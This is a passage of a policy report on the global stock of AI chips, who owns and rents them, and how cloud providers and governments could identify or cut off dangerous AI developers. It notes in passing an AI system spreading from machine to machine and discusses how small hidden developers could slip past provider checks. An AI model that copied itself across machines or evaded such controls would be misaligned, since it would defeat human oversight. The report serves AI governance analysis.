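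In both versions, the hyperscalers' share of Nvidia's sales peaked in the quarter to October 2025 and was clearly lower by the following spring. The decline paused in the quarter to October 2026, when Hyperscale revenue rose 23% from the previous quarter to $60.1 billion and revenue from other customers rose 18% to $47.5 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. Over the whole year, however, Hyperscale revenue grew 71%, while revenue from other customers grew 195%. Nvidia credits part of the latest growth outside Hyperscale to neoclouds and to AI developers that have begun to build their own data centres, according to IT Masters Mag's *Nvidia Q3 2027*.

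Nvidia's forecasts deserve more caution than its accounts. Investors worry that the company depends on a handful of buyers, so it has good reason to emphasise the others. In May its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told investors that the non-hyperscale category would "be larger over time" (Gizmodo). In August its finance chief, Colette Kress, said that these customers would make up roughly half of the data-centre business, remarks that Fortune (2026) describes as a rebuttal to talk of an AI bubble. The non-hyperscale share fell by about one percentage point in the following quarter.

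Nvidia's sales also leave out many of the hyperscalers' chips, because Google and Amazon get many of theirs elsewhere. Google took delivery of roughly 2 million TPUs a year in 2024 and 2025, and some analysts forecast more than 4 million for 2026. Google won't own all of these, because Anthropic has ordered $21 billion worth from Broadcom, Google's partner in making them. Epoch AI estimates that the deliveries to Anthropic planned for 2026 come to about 600,000 chips, which is around 1.4 million H100e, or 10–20% of the year's TPUs. The hyperscalers' combined capital expenditure rose from $140.6 billion in the last quarter of 2025 to $156.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

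How much could all this move the 71%? Quite a lot, because the stock grows so fast that one year's purchases outweigh everything bought before. Suppose it triples again in 2026, which Epoch AI considers likely. Then two thirds of the chips at the end of the year will be new. If the five companies buy a share *s* of the new chips, their share of the total will be

(71% + 2*s*) / 3

If the largest cloud companies buy 60% of the new chips, they will end the year with about 64% of the total stock of AI chips, and if they buy 75%, with about 74%. They seem to be taking half of Nvidia's output or slightly more, along with nearly all of the TPUs and Trainium chips, so a share in the sixties is a reasonable guess. That guess depends heavily on how many TPUs Google actually receives.

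For a government that wants to deny someone computing power, growth in the total stock probably matters more than whether the five companies end up with 64% or 74% of it. If they kept 71% while the stock tripled to 60 million H100e, everyone else would own over 17 million, nearly as much as the whole world had bought by the end of 2025.

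## AI computing capacity outside the largest cloud companies

At the end of 2025, owners other than the five largest cloud companies held 5.8 million H100e of AI computing capacity. Researchers can attribute a little under half of it to particular companies or to legal purchases and production in China. The rest is spread among owners who publish little. Only a small part of the 5.8 million H100e was available to new customers.

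| Owners | H100e at the end of 2025 | Quality of the estimate | Could a stranger rent it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | 850,000 | Good, based on company filings | Rarely, because large customers hold long contracts |
| xAI | 550,000 | Fairly good, based on its two main sites | Probably not in 2025, possibly since |
| Tesla | 120,000 | The company's own figure | No sign of it |
| Chinese owners, official Nvidia purchases | 400,000 | Fair | Unknown |
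| Chinese owners, mainly Huawei chips | 700,000–900,000 | Rough | Unknown |
| Chinese owners, smuggled chips | 290,000–1.6 million | Very rough | Unknown |
| Smaller neoclouds, national projects and everyone else | 1.5–2.8 million | Very rough, found by subtraction | Some of it, mostly in small orders |

### CoreWeave

Epoch AI estimates that CoreWeave owned the equivalent of 852,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 811,000 to 866,000. The range is narrow because CoreWeave is a listed company that does little except rent out AI chips, so its filings describe its fleet quite well.

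CoreWeave reported 53,000 chips and 70 megawatts of power capacity at the end of 2023, and 250,000 chips and 360 megawatts a year later. It therefore added 197,000 chips and 290 megawatts during 2024, assuming it retired none:

290,000,000 watts / 197,000 chips ≈ 1,472 watts per chip

Nearly all of these chips were H100s or H200s, which draw up to 700 watts each. The remaining power goes to the rest of the server and nearby computing equipment. Epoch checked the result against the H100 server's specifications, which gave 1,454 watts.

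In 2025 CoreWeave reported only its power capacity, which reached 850 megawatts by December. Newer chips need more power, about 2,080 watts for a B200 and 2,258 for a B300, including each chip's share of the power used by other equipment. Epoch concludes that the added 490 megawatts powered about 247,000 chips, bringing the installed fleet to the equivalent of 781,000 H100s. At plausible rental prices, a fleet of that size would have earned about $4.9 billion over the year, close to CoreWeave's actual revenue of $5.1 billion.

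The rest of the 852,000 are chips that CoreWeave had bought but not yet switched on. Epoch's write-up gives their number as 79,000, but its totals imply only about 23,000. The 79,000 figure looks like a full quarter's installations, so it is probably a mistake and the total is probably correct.

The same method works for later power figures. CoreWeave had 1.5 gigawatts running by the middle of 2026, according to The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Reports $2.58 Billion Q2 2026 Revenue Amid Infrastructure Expansion* (2026). Filling the additional 650 megawatts with B300s would add about 288,000 chips. At 864 H100e per megawatt, Epoch AI's estimate for Oracle's Abilene site, the extra power would add about 560,000 H100e, for a total of roughly 1.3 million.

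Very little of this capacity lacked a customer. In November 2025 CoreWeave reported a backlog of over $55 billion in signed business, against quarterly revenue of $1.4 billion, and described the industry as "capacity constrained" (CoreWeave's *Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025)). By June 2026 the backlog was $104 billion, about ten years of revenue at that quarter's rate. CoreWeave had also contracted for 3.7 gigawatts of power. Even if all of that had been running and earning as much per megawatt as the capacity already in use, the backlog would have equaled about four years of revenue.

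### Smaller neoclouds and national projects

Nobody seems to have published a good estimate of the smaller neoclouds' combined capacity. CoreWeave has cited a third-party estimate that it was larger than the next 15 neoclouds in the United States and Europe combined. If the estimate is right and refers to computing power, those 15 companies had fewer than 852,000 H100e in total, or under 57,000 each on average. But CoreWeave has an interest in the claim, and the estimate leaves out Asia and companies smaller than those 15.

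Subtracting CoreWeave, xAI, Tesla and China's legal purchases and domestic chips from the 5.8 million leaves about 3.1 million. Some of those chips have probably been smuggled into China. If Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 is right, at most roughly 2.4 million remain for the smaller neoclouds, national projects, ordinary companies, universities and government laboratories. Epoch's range for smuggling would put that limit between 1.5 million and 2.8 million, and each percentage point of error in the five largest companies' 71% share would move it by another 200,000. Epoch thinks neoclouds may own most of the Nvidia chips in this group.

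The national projects overlap with the neoclouds, so adding the two would count many chips twice. Governments promote these projects, but companies generally own them, and many of the owners are neoclouds based outside the United States. Nvidia uses the term "sovereign AI" for projects meant to give a country its own AI capacity, and attributes 15% of its 2025 data-centre revenue to them. It says the main customers are based in Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom. Epoch calls "sovereign AI" a marketing term with no clear definition.

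Nvidia's data-centre revenue for the year was about $200 billion, so sovereign customers' 15% share came to roughly $30 billion. Epoch puts the price of Nvidia's GB200 racks at just under $50,000 per chip, including networking. At that price, $30 billion buys at least 600,000 chips, or about 1.4 million H100e. The true H100e figure is probably somewhat lower, since some of the money bought older chips with less computing power per dollar, but it could easily be over a million.

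A neocloud that owns a national project may rent chips to outsiders like any other provider. A developer in hiding would still have reason to avoid it, because the government that promoted the project is likely to take an interest in who uses it. The US government also has close ties with the countries Nvidia names, so it might get their cooperation by asking. It is harder to get cooperation from dozens of small private companies, some of which may not appear on any list.

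### xAI and Tesla

xAI had about 550,000 H100e at its two large sites near Memphis at the end of 2025. The older one, Colossus 1, accounts for around 300,000. Epoch AI bases the total on the capacity running at each site, so it probably misses some chips that xAI owned but had not installed. A reported third site near Atlanta has about 12,000 chips, too few to change the picture.

xAI began renting out this fleet in 2026, when it agreed to lease all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic. A lease that large doesn't help small customers, but Elon Musk told investors in October that "dozens of smaller companies" also wanted to rent, according to *The Pump Before the Dump* (Waters, 2026), a commentary on AI finance. xAI was also planning to expand Colossus 2 to around 1.4 million H100e, more than CoreWeave's whole fleet in mid-2026.

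Tesla reported 120,000 H100 equivalents of training capacity in September 2025. It hasn't explained how it converts its chips into this unit, and Epoch accepts the number as reported. Tesla uses the chips mainly for self-driving, and there is no sign that it rents them out.

### Chinese owners

Epoch AI's median estimate is that Chinese companies had bought about 400,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) from Nvidia through official channels by the end of 2025. Domestic production and other legal imports bring the total to roughly 1.1 to 1.3 million H100e. This range follows from two ratios in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which compares smuggled chips with China's other supplies. Without the official Nvidia purchases, the total is 700,000 to 900,000 H100e, nearly all from Huawei.

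Measured by rated chip speed, Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of new AI compute, but Epoch AI warns that this may not hold for real work. Epoch AI's ownership data includes only one Chinese chipmaker, Huawei, so its domestic total for China is probably too low.

Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips total 660,000 H100e, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate combines two calculations. The first starts from cases alleged by prosecutors and journalists, which add up to almost 300,000 H100e, and adjusts for false allegations and undetected smuggling to give a median of 530,000. The second estimates the volume traded by sellers of smuggled chips inside China and gives 700,000.

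The range is wide mostly because the detection rate is uncertain. Epoch assumes that investigators and reporters have found between 10% and 80% of the smuggled chips, with 25% as the middle value. It bases this partly on an analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, and evidence from those fields may not apply to AI chips.

Other estimates are similar. *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025), from the US security think tank CNAS, estimates that 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips were smuggled to China in 2024 alone. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk put the total through 2025 at 452,000 H100e. These estimates are not independent, because ChinaTalk's and part of Epoch's build on the CNAS figure. If all three rely on a wrong figure for how much a typical seller trades, they will all be wrong in the same direction.

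Customs records offer a more independent check. Using these and data on China's domestic production, Epoch AI estimates that about 10% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in China. The ownership figures imply 6% without smuggled chips and 9% with the median estimate of smuggling. The two datasets are only loosely comparable because they cover different periods and the first tracks chips by location rather than by owner.

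Official sales have since resumed. Nvidia shipped $2.4 billion of H100-generation products to China in the three months to October 2026, according to Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026). At about $25,000 a chip, that would be up to 96,000 H100e, almost a quarter of everything China had officially bought from Nvidia by the end of 2025.

A Chinese owner could ignore a refusal organised by Washington, but it is unclear how many of these chips a foreign developer could rent. Epoch doesn't separate Chinese cloud companies from owners that use their chips only themselves. Some Chinese companies reportedly rent American chips in other countries, which suggests that good chips are scarce in China and that few sit idle. Individual sites are also smaller than in the United States. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity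 of Colossus 2. If Colossus 2 has reached its planned 1.4 million H100e, Horinger has about 100,000, which is still ten times what a ten-thousand-chip project needs.

### Consumer graphics cards

These totals exclude the graphics cards in gaming computers, which can also run and train AI models. No published estimate of their combined AI computing power seems to exist, though it could be large. As an illustration with round numbers, 100 million cards that each had a twentieth of an H100's peak speed would provide 5 million H100e, almost as much as all the data-centre chips outside the five largest companies.

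Most of that power would be useless for a large training run. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, enough for the 70-gigabyte model in the earlier example. A high-end gaming card such as the RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes, so storing that model's parameters alone would take three cards, and many ordinary cards have 12 gigabytes or less. Cards in different homes must also exchange results over the internet, which is thousands of times slower than the links between neighbouring chips in a data centre, so they would sit idle most of the time. Their owners might also switch them off at any time.

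A few dozen gaming cards in one room avoid some of these problems and can be adequate for running or fine-tuning a small model. Developers can also rent such cards instead of buying them. GPUTable's *Live Cloud GPU Prices*, a comparison site covering more than 35 providers, lists gaming cards alongside data-centre chips, with an RTX 4090 at six cents an hour. This option could remain open even if a government cut a developer off from every H100.

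### How much is for hire

No source gives the share of neocloud chips available at a given time, but prices and contracts suggest it was very small for most of 2026.

Most rented chips are on contracts of six months or longer, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), which draws on a monthly survey of more than 100 buyers and sellers. AI developers dominate the market for four- and five-year contracts, where a single deal may cover 50 megawatts, or about 24,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. Hyperscalers sometimes sign these deals too, so some of the chips neoclouds own are already committed to one of the five companies a government would press first.

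By March 2026, AI chips available to rent without a long commitment had sold out. When SemiAnalysis, which helps customers find computing power, looked for just 64 H100s or H200s, half of the providers it asked had none. Customers had already booked all the capacity due to come into service before August or September. The price of an H100 on a one-year contract had risen almost 40%, from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35. By May, rental prices had risen about 30% in 2026, according to Epoch AI, which thought the most likely cause was the growth of OpenAI and Anthropic.

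Prices kept rising into the autumn. On 1 October Nebius, one of the larger neoclouds, raised its hourly price without a long contract from $3.85 to $4.50 for an H100 and from $7.85 to $9.50 for a B300, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* (2026). Later that month, Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reported that prices had risen since January by 35% for the H100, 120% for the B200 and 160% for the H200. The H200's advantage over the H100 is its memory, so customers may be paying for the ability to run models rather than to train them. Nvidia said in November that some customers had renewed contracts for H100-generation chips at up to twice the original price. Nvidia sells the chips and benefits from such reports, but the independent figures also show prices rising.

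The exact price is less certain. In mid-October, the H100 rented for $2.74 an hour in an index of actual neocloud transactions, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). S&P Global Energy, which launched its own daily price assessments in late 2026, notes that rates vary with the provider, type of service and contract structure. A new customer who wants a few chips at short notice would probably pay closer to the advertised price.

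The first signs of a weaker market appeared at the end of November. SpaceX cut rental prices by up to 35% for Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which include the B200 and B300, according to Benzinga's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates* (2026). EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reports that in the same week the B300's price fell 5.7% to $10.85 an hour, while the B200's rose 4.7% to $9.52 and H100 and H200 prices also rose. One seller's discount and one week of mixed price changes are not enough to show that the shortage is over.

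If it does end, small providers may become less careful about their customers. Waters describes neoclouds under heavy financial strain, including Nscale, whose debt rose from $137 million to $5.5 billion in three months. He is openly pessimistic about the industry, but the incentive he points to is real enough, because a company with large loans and idle machines gains more from an extra customer than a company with a waiting list does.

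Even in a very tight market, small orders are much easier to fill than large ones. If 1% of the 2.4 million H100e held by smaller neoclouds and other minor owners were available, that would be 24,000 H100e, but they would be scattered over so many owners that a developer could hardly assemble ten thousand in one place. A developer who needs eight chips could try any of the 34 providers in EconoTimes' sample of advertised prices. At Nebius's October rate, eight H100s cost about $26,000 for thirty days. If every provider is full, another customer may have chips to sublet, since SemiAnalysis has heard of customers dividing up the clusters they rent and subletting the parts.

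## Owning chips, using them and being able to refuse customers

A company that sublets part of a rented cluster decides who uses those chips without owning any of them. An owner that keeps every chip for its own products has no outside customers to refuse. The five largest cloud companies can therefore own 71% of the world's AI compute without controlling the same share of other people's projects.

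The effect of refusing a customer depends on how the owner uses its chips. If it uses them itself, a refusal takes nothing away from a developer, who could not have rented them anyway. If it rents them out, it can turn the developer away or close the developer's account. If a customer rents the chips and then sublets them, either the owner or that intermediary can cut off the end user, provided it knows who that is.

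### Who uses the compute

Epoch AI has estimated how much compute five leading developers had running for research, training and inference at the end of 2025. The September 2026 edition covers only US developers, but Epoch AI (2026) believes these five had more compute than any other developers in the world.

| Developer | H100e in use, end of 2025 | 90% confidence interval | Main owners of the chips |
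|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta |
| xAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | xAI, now part of SpaceX |

The OpenAI estimate is fairly solid because the company has published its power capacity, which grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts that power into chips by assuming that each year's new chips matched the mix Nvidia was selling. It also separately estimates the total from the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing in 2025. At the rental prices of the time, that comes to 1.64 million H100e, close to the 1.74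 million from the power method.

The Anthropic estimate is weaker because it rests mainly on a memo to investors in which OpenAI put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, and OpenAI had an obvious reason to make its rival look small. Anthropic reportedly spent 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025, and 42% of OpenAI's compute would be about 730,000 H100e, below the bottom of the estimated range. Epoch AI suggests that spending may understate Anthropic's compute, because much of its growth may have come late in the year and the Amazon and Google chips it rents are cheaper than Nvidia's. The data centres support a higher figure. An Amazon campus in Indiana, widely reported to have been built for Anthropic, held about 470,000 H100e. Including a second site in Mississippi, Amazon's own chips probably gave Anthropic 500,000 to 700,000 H100e.

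Those two sites matter more for leverage over Anthropic than Amazon's share of the world's chips does. If Amazon had refused to serve Anthropic at the end of 2025, Anthropic would have lost roughly 40% to 60% of its compute at once.

In May 2026 Epoch AI concluded that the five developers together probably had less than half of the world's running compute. The September figures add up to 6.1 million H100e, which is 38% of the running total if chips take one quarter to install. If they take two quarters, the share is just over half, or about 47% after accounting for Google and Meta also having fewer chips running.

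OpenAI and Anthropic's share of the world's AI computing power is probably rising. They used about 18% of it at the end of 2025. If they quadruple their compute in 2026 while the world's stock triples, as Epoch AI considers likely, they will end the year with about 24%. As these two companies book more chips, other customers will find it harder to get any.

### What Google and Meta keep for themselves

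Google's finance chief has said that about half of the company's machine-learning compute went to its cloud business in 2025, and Google expected slightly more than half in 2026. Outsiders get less than this, because the cloud business also runs Google's own Gemini models for corporate customers. Epoch AI guesses that work related to DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, took 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half. DeepMind's share of the total was therefore

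0.5 × 35% + 0.5 × 57% = 46%

The remaining 65% of the cloud half, about a third of all Google's compute, went to outside customers and to running other companies' models. If the same split applies to the 5 million H100e that Google owned, about 1.6 million served outsiders and 3.4 million served Google itself.

Meta owned another 2.3 million H100e and sold no cloud services. About half of its running chips went to its AI laboratory, and most of the rest to the systems that select which posts and advertisements people see. Google and Meta together kept about 5.7 million H100e for themselves, or 28% of the world total. Subtracting this from the five companies' 71% share leaves at most 43% that they could have been renting to others. The plausible range for Google's split changes this figure by only two or three points. The true figure is lower, because Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle also use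 some of their own chips, and nobody outside the companies seems to know how many.

The five companies may still control most of the rental market, because many other owners, such as Tesla, also keep their chips for their own use. But the five could take away much less compute from customers than they own.

### Meta, Microsoft and xAI

Meta may enter the rental business. In July 2026 it was forming a business to sell spare computing power, according to The Straits Times' *Meta planning cloud business to sell AI computing power*. Its options included charging developers for access to models running on its machines and renting out the machines directly, as CoreWeave does. Mark Zuckerberg confirmed the same month that Meta was exploring the idea (Dina, *Zuckerberg*, 2026). It is unclear whether Meta has signed any customers since.

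Meta also remains a large customer. In early December it was reportedly negotiating to rent 375 megawatts from Crux AI, three quarters of what Crux plans to have running in 2027, and to rent TPUs from Google under a separate contract (tradingcenter.it's *Meta tratta 375 megawatt con Crux AI*). A company can rent out chips while renting others, since its needs vary by site and by month. If Meta rented out a tenth of the 1.7 million H100e it had running at the end of 2025, it could supply seventeen projects of ten thousand chips each. A government asking providers to refuse a customer could have ignored Meta in 2025, but might soon need its cooperation.

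Microsoft, by contrast, controls chips it doesn't own. One unnamed customer provided 72% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025 and 45% in the first quarter of 2026, and Epoch AI is almost certain that it is Microsoft. If Microsoft's share of CoreWeave's chips matched its share of revenue, it was renting about 350,000 H100e in early 2026. The 71% excludes these chips because ownership data count them as CoreWeave's. But while the contract lasts, Microsoft decides which of its customers can use them, so a developer that Microsoft refused could not simply rent the same chips from CoreWeave.

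Pressing CoreWeave about one of Microsoft's customers might achieve much less. CoreWeave may know only that Microsoft is renting the machines, in which case it would have to cut off Microsoft entirely or do nothing.

Microsoft also runs OpenAI's models for its own customers, on chips that may equal up to a quarter of OpenAI's own fleet. OpenAI may be unable to move these chips to its research, and since April 2026 OpenAI has received no share of the revenue from them. Microsoft can refuse a user of this service without involving OpenAI.

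xAI shows how quickly a company that uses its own chips can become a provider. Under the lease signed in May 2026, Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2. Colossus 1 alone equals almost a quarter of what Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. xAI competes with Anthropic, so it might have commercial reasons to end the lease as well as any that a government gave it. But the lease brings in $15 billion a year. If a third of that were profit, even a certain fine of $1 billion would not make refusal worthwhile.

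Google, which owns more AI compute than anyone else, has also agreed to rent about 280,000 H100e from xAI's parent company, SpaceX, for $920 million a month from October 2026. Reflection AI, a much smaller developer, has a contract with SpaceX worth $150 million a month, which would pay for about 46,000 H100e at Google's price. SpaceX is therefore already a possible supplier for developers much smaller than Anthropic.

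### What a provider can do

Heim and colleagues divide a provider's possible contribution to AI regulation into four roles. The first is securing, which means protecting models and data from physical and electronic theft. This affects leverage because anyone who steals a finished model can skip pretraining, just like someone who downloads an open-weight model. The provider can't prevent theft alone, since a developer with poor security can lose its model however well the data centre is guarded.

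Record keeping requires less new effort, because providers already track how much each customer uses for billing and for managing their machines. If they also know who is behind an account, investigators can use these records after an incident to trace the people responsible. Being traced may be a greater danger to a hidden developer than losing the account, which it could replace.

Verifying means checking who the customer is, what type of work it is doing, and whether this matches what it has told the provider or a regulator. Enforcing means limiting or ending the customer's access. For example, a provider might refuse to run an unlicensed model or shut down an AI system that was spreading from machine to machine.

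Heim and colleagues treat reporting to the government as a separate matter. A provider can keep records for years and release them only when it receives a warrant, or the law can require it to report every very large training run immediately.

### Why the purpose of a job is hard to see

A bill shows how many chips a customer rented and for how long, which sets an upper limit on how much computation the job used. Measurements of how busy the chips were give a more precise estimate.

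Hardware data can also indicate the type of job. Heavy, steady traffic between thousands of chips suggests a large training run, while the load from inference rises and falls with the number of users. Heim and colleagues think providers could probably learn to tell the two apart without reading a customer's code or data, but they warn that the methods still need to become harder to fool.

Readings from the chips don't reveal a customer's purpose, because the arithmetic is the same whatever the numbers represent. If a hospital and a group of poisoners each fine-tuned the same open-weight model on the same amount of text, they would rent the same chips for the same time and produce almost identical readings. To tell them apart, the provider would have to look at the text, which customers generally expect it not to do. Heim and colleagues say that providers can't currently check what data a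 customer used, or whether it ran a particular safety test, without direct access to its code and data. They hope that "confidential computing", which protects data even while a chip is processing it, will eventually let customers prove such facts without revealing the rest. Providers could then demand this proof, but somebody would have to decide which facts distinguish a dangerous project from a harmless one.

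This works much better for large orders than for small ones. Very few of a provider's customers want 100,000 chips, so it can afford to investigate each of them. Far more want eight chips, and each brings in too little money to pay for much scrutiny.

Suppose 10,000 customers each rent eight chips in a given month, and two of them have dangerous projects. A test that catches both but wrongly flags 1% of the others would flag about 100 innocent customers. A test based only on billing and hardware data would do far worse, because it couldn't distinguish a dangerous job from an innocent one of the same size and type. Heim and colleagues avoid this problem by confining their scheme to very large customers, but that wouldn't help a government worried about small hidden developers, which would have to rely mainly on identity checks or a tip from elsewhere.

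### Which governments can reach which providers

The US government has legal power over more providers than any other government does. The five largest cloud companies are headquartered in the United States, as are CoreWeave and xAI. Together these seven companies owned about 78% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. American courts can fine them and order them to act, even when the data centre is abroad.

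The US government can also put pressure on many foreign providers, because its export law continues to apply to American chips after they are sold. A neocloud in Malaysia that runs Nvidia chips has to take American licence requirements into account even if it has no American office or customers. Providers must also obey the government of the country where their machines are. Singapore and Malaysia, for example, have both been investigating whether servers sent through Malaysia were then sent elsewhere in breach of their rules.

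European governments can put pressure on companies based in Europe and on American companies that do business there. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union sanctioned it. Nayara went to court in India, and Microsoft restored the services within days. Several governments can easily put pressure on a provider that operates in many countries, but they may give it conflicting orders.

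Chinese cloud companies that run Huawei chips are largely beyond Western pressure. Those that use Nvidia chips have more to lose, especially now that official sales have resumed, but their own government can order them to keep serving a customer.

### Identity checks and remote access in US law

American cloud companies still seem to have no general duty to verify who their customers are, but the United States came close to requiring them to identify foreign ones. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI called for such checks, and for reports when foreign customers trained highly capable models. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule to carry this out. President Trump revoked the order a year later, and the proposed rule appears never to have become final, although an earlier order from January 2021 also provided a basis for the identity checks.

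Washington has instead used export controls, which focus on China. For several years these left a gap for rented chips. A rule of October 2023 barred exports of advanced chips to third countries if they were "for an entity" with its headquarters in China, but didn't explicitly mention renting, as The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, had advised that supplying computing power was not an export, because the provider shipped nothing to the user. Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips could apparently rent them in Southeast Asia, and data centres opened there to serve them.

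A BIS rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 aims to close this gap. BIS says it wants to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions "through remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries" (BIS (2026)). Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if they know it will provide more than a certain amount of computing power to a company based in China, Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as Iran. The rule also covers computing power provided to companies whose ultimate parent is based in one of those places.

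The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of binary digits in each number it processes. An H100 has a TPP of 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800, so the threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s. That many chips would need about thirteen months to complete the training run that took ten thousand chips thirty days in the earlier example. The limit applies to the combined capacity of linked data centres, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

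Chips already installed may also need authorisation if the data centre starts using them for restricted customers. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that the rule covers intermediaries who train or provide models for companies in the restricted countries, so a data centre may have to find out who its customers work for. Operators have a 90-day transition period to sort out existing arrangements.

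BIS enforces the identity checks indirectly, by expecting chip suppliers to obtain records of how a data centre checks its customers. If the data centre won't provide them, BIS presumes the supplier knows of a forbidden use. A data centre that wants more chips therefore has a strong reason to learn who owns its customers, even if its own country's laws don't require it.

The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts recipients headquartered in the United States (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). A similar requirement for the United Arab Emirates exempts certain preapproved companies, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). These exemptions may increase the share of chips in those countries that belongs to companies Washington can easily reach.

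The rule may not survive in this form. It is an interim rule, open for comments until 19 January 2027, and may go beyond what Congress has authorised. BIS previously supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it power over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed new legislation (WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026)). The House of Representatives passed the bill, but by November the Senate had not. BIS now maintains that renting restricted chips to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023. This is hard to reconcile with its earlier advice, so a company facing punishment for past rentals would have a good argument in court.

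BIS had already taken a softer step in May 2026, issuing guidance that the licence requirement depends on where a company is headquartered as well as where the chips go. Data centres that had received chips without the necessary licence could keep using them until further notice, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement* (2026).

A January 2026 rule also requires buyers of certain chips licensed for sale to China to screen their customers to prevent unauthorised remote access (Federal Register, 2026). The Cloud Security Act, a bill introduced in June, would let cloud companies voluntarily report to the Commerce Department any suspected misuse by foreign adversaries, according to IANS' *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026).

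These measures would do little against a hidden developer with no links to China or another restricted country. The November rule applies according to who owns the customer and how much it rents, so a dangerous project run by five people in Canada would not trigger it. The rule could still help indirectly, because data centre operators can reuse the records from these customer checks for other purposes. This is less likely to help with very small customers, because a threshold of 760 H100s gives operators little reason to investigate them.

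### Identity rules in the EU and China

The European Union's AI Act places duties on companies that develop, supply or use AI systems, but it does not require cloud companies to identify everyone who rents a chip. EU data-protection law also limits what providers can do with information about individuals. It is usually less strict about information on companies, as Heim and colleagues point out, so it should hinder checks on large corporate customers less.

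China has gone further with identity checks in general. Its Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, requires several kinds of network service to collect users' real identities, and the big Chinese cloud companies normally verify customers before renting them machines. A Chinese provider may therefore know its customers better than an American one does. Whether it would share that knowledge with a foreign government, or close an account at a foreign government's request, depends on politics.

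### When companies have refused

Refusals by chip suppliers are easier to find than refusals by companies that rent chips out. In 2024 the US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based provider suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. It asked Nvidia for records in May 2025, and the next month Nvidia put Megaspeed on its no-sell list (The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026)). This didn't stop Megaspeed from using the chips it already had, and in November 2026 The Korea Times still described the company as supplying computing power to Chinese customers from data centres in Southeast Asia. That month Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, so a suspect customer can expose a supplier to much more than fines.

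Nvidia has since adopted a broader policy of refusing to sell to buyers that rent more than half of their GPUs to Chinese companies, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*, and has warned customers that they could face prosecution if the Remote Access Security Act passes. Nvidia changed its behaviour before the bill became law, which is what facilitator pressure is supposed to achieve. But the policy is crude, because a provider with 10,000 GPUs could rent 4,900 of them to Chinese companies and still qualify.

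The best-known case of a cloud company cutting off a customer over the customer's conduct involves Microsoft and Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit. In August 2025 the Guardian and two partner publications reported that the unit was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of huge numbers of Palestinian phone calls. Microsoft investigated, and in September it disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services. Microsoft said it had relied on its own business records and had not looked at the customer's data.

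Microsoft had billed the unit for this storage all along, but the records became incriminating only after journalists reported what the unit was storing. The customer was also a known part of a friendly government's armed forces, not an anonymous group behind a front company. Even so, Microsoft acted late. According to the Guardian's sources, the unit had moved the recordings out of Microsoft's data centre in the Netherlands within days of the first report, several weeks before the refusal.

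## Compute needed to train, adapt and run a dangerous model

Nobody knows how much compute it takes to make a dangerous model. The amount depends on the type of danger, the developer's methods and data, and when the model is made, because algorithms keep getting more efficient. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026) calls a model catastrophically dangerous if it could cause catastrophic harm itself, could substantially help someone build a model that would, or could do either after modification. A model that helps novices make biological weapons and a model that automates AI research would both qualify, and we have no reason to expect them to need the same amount of compute.

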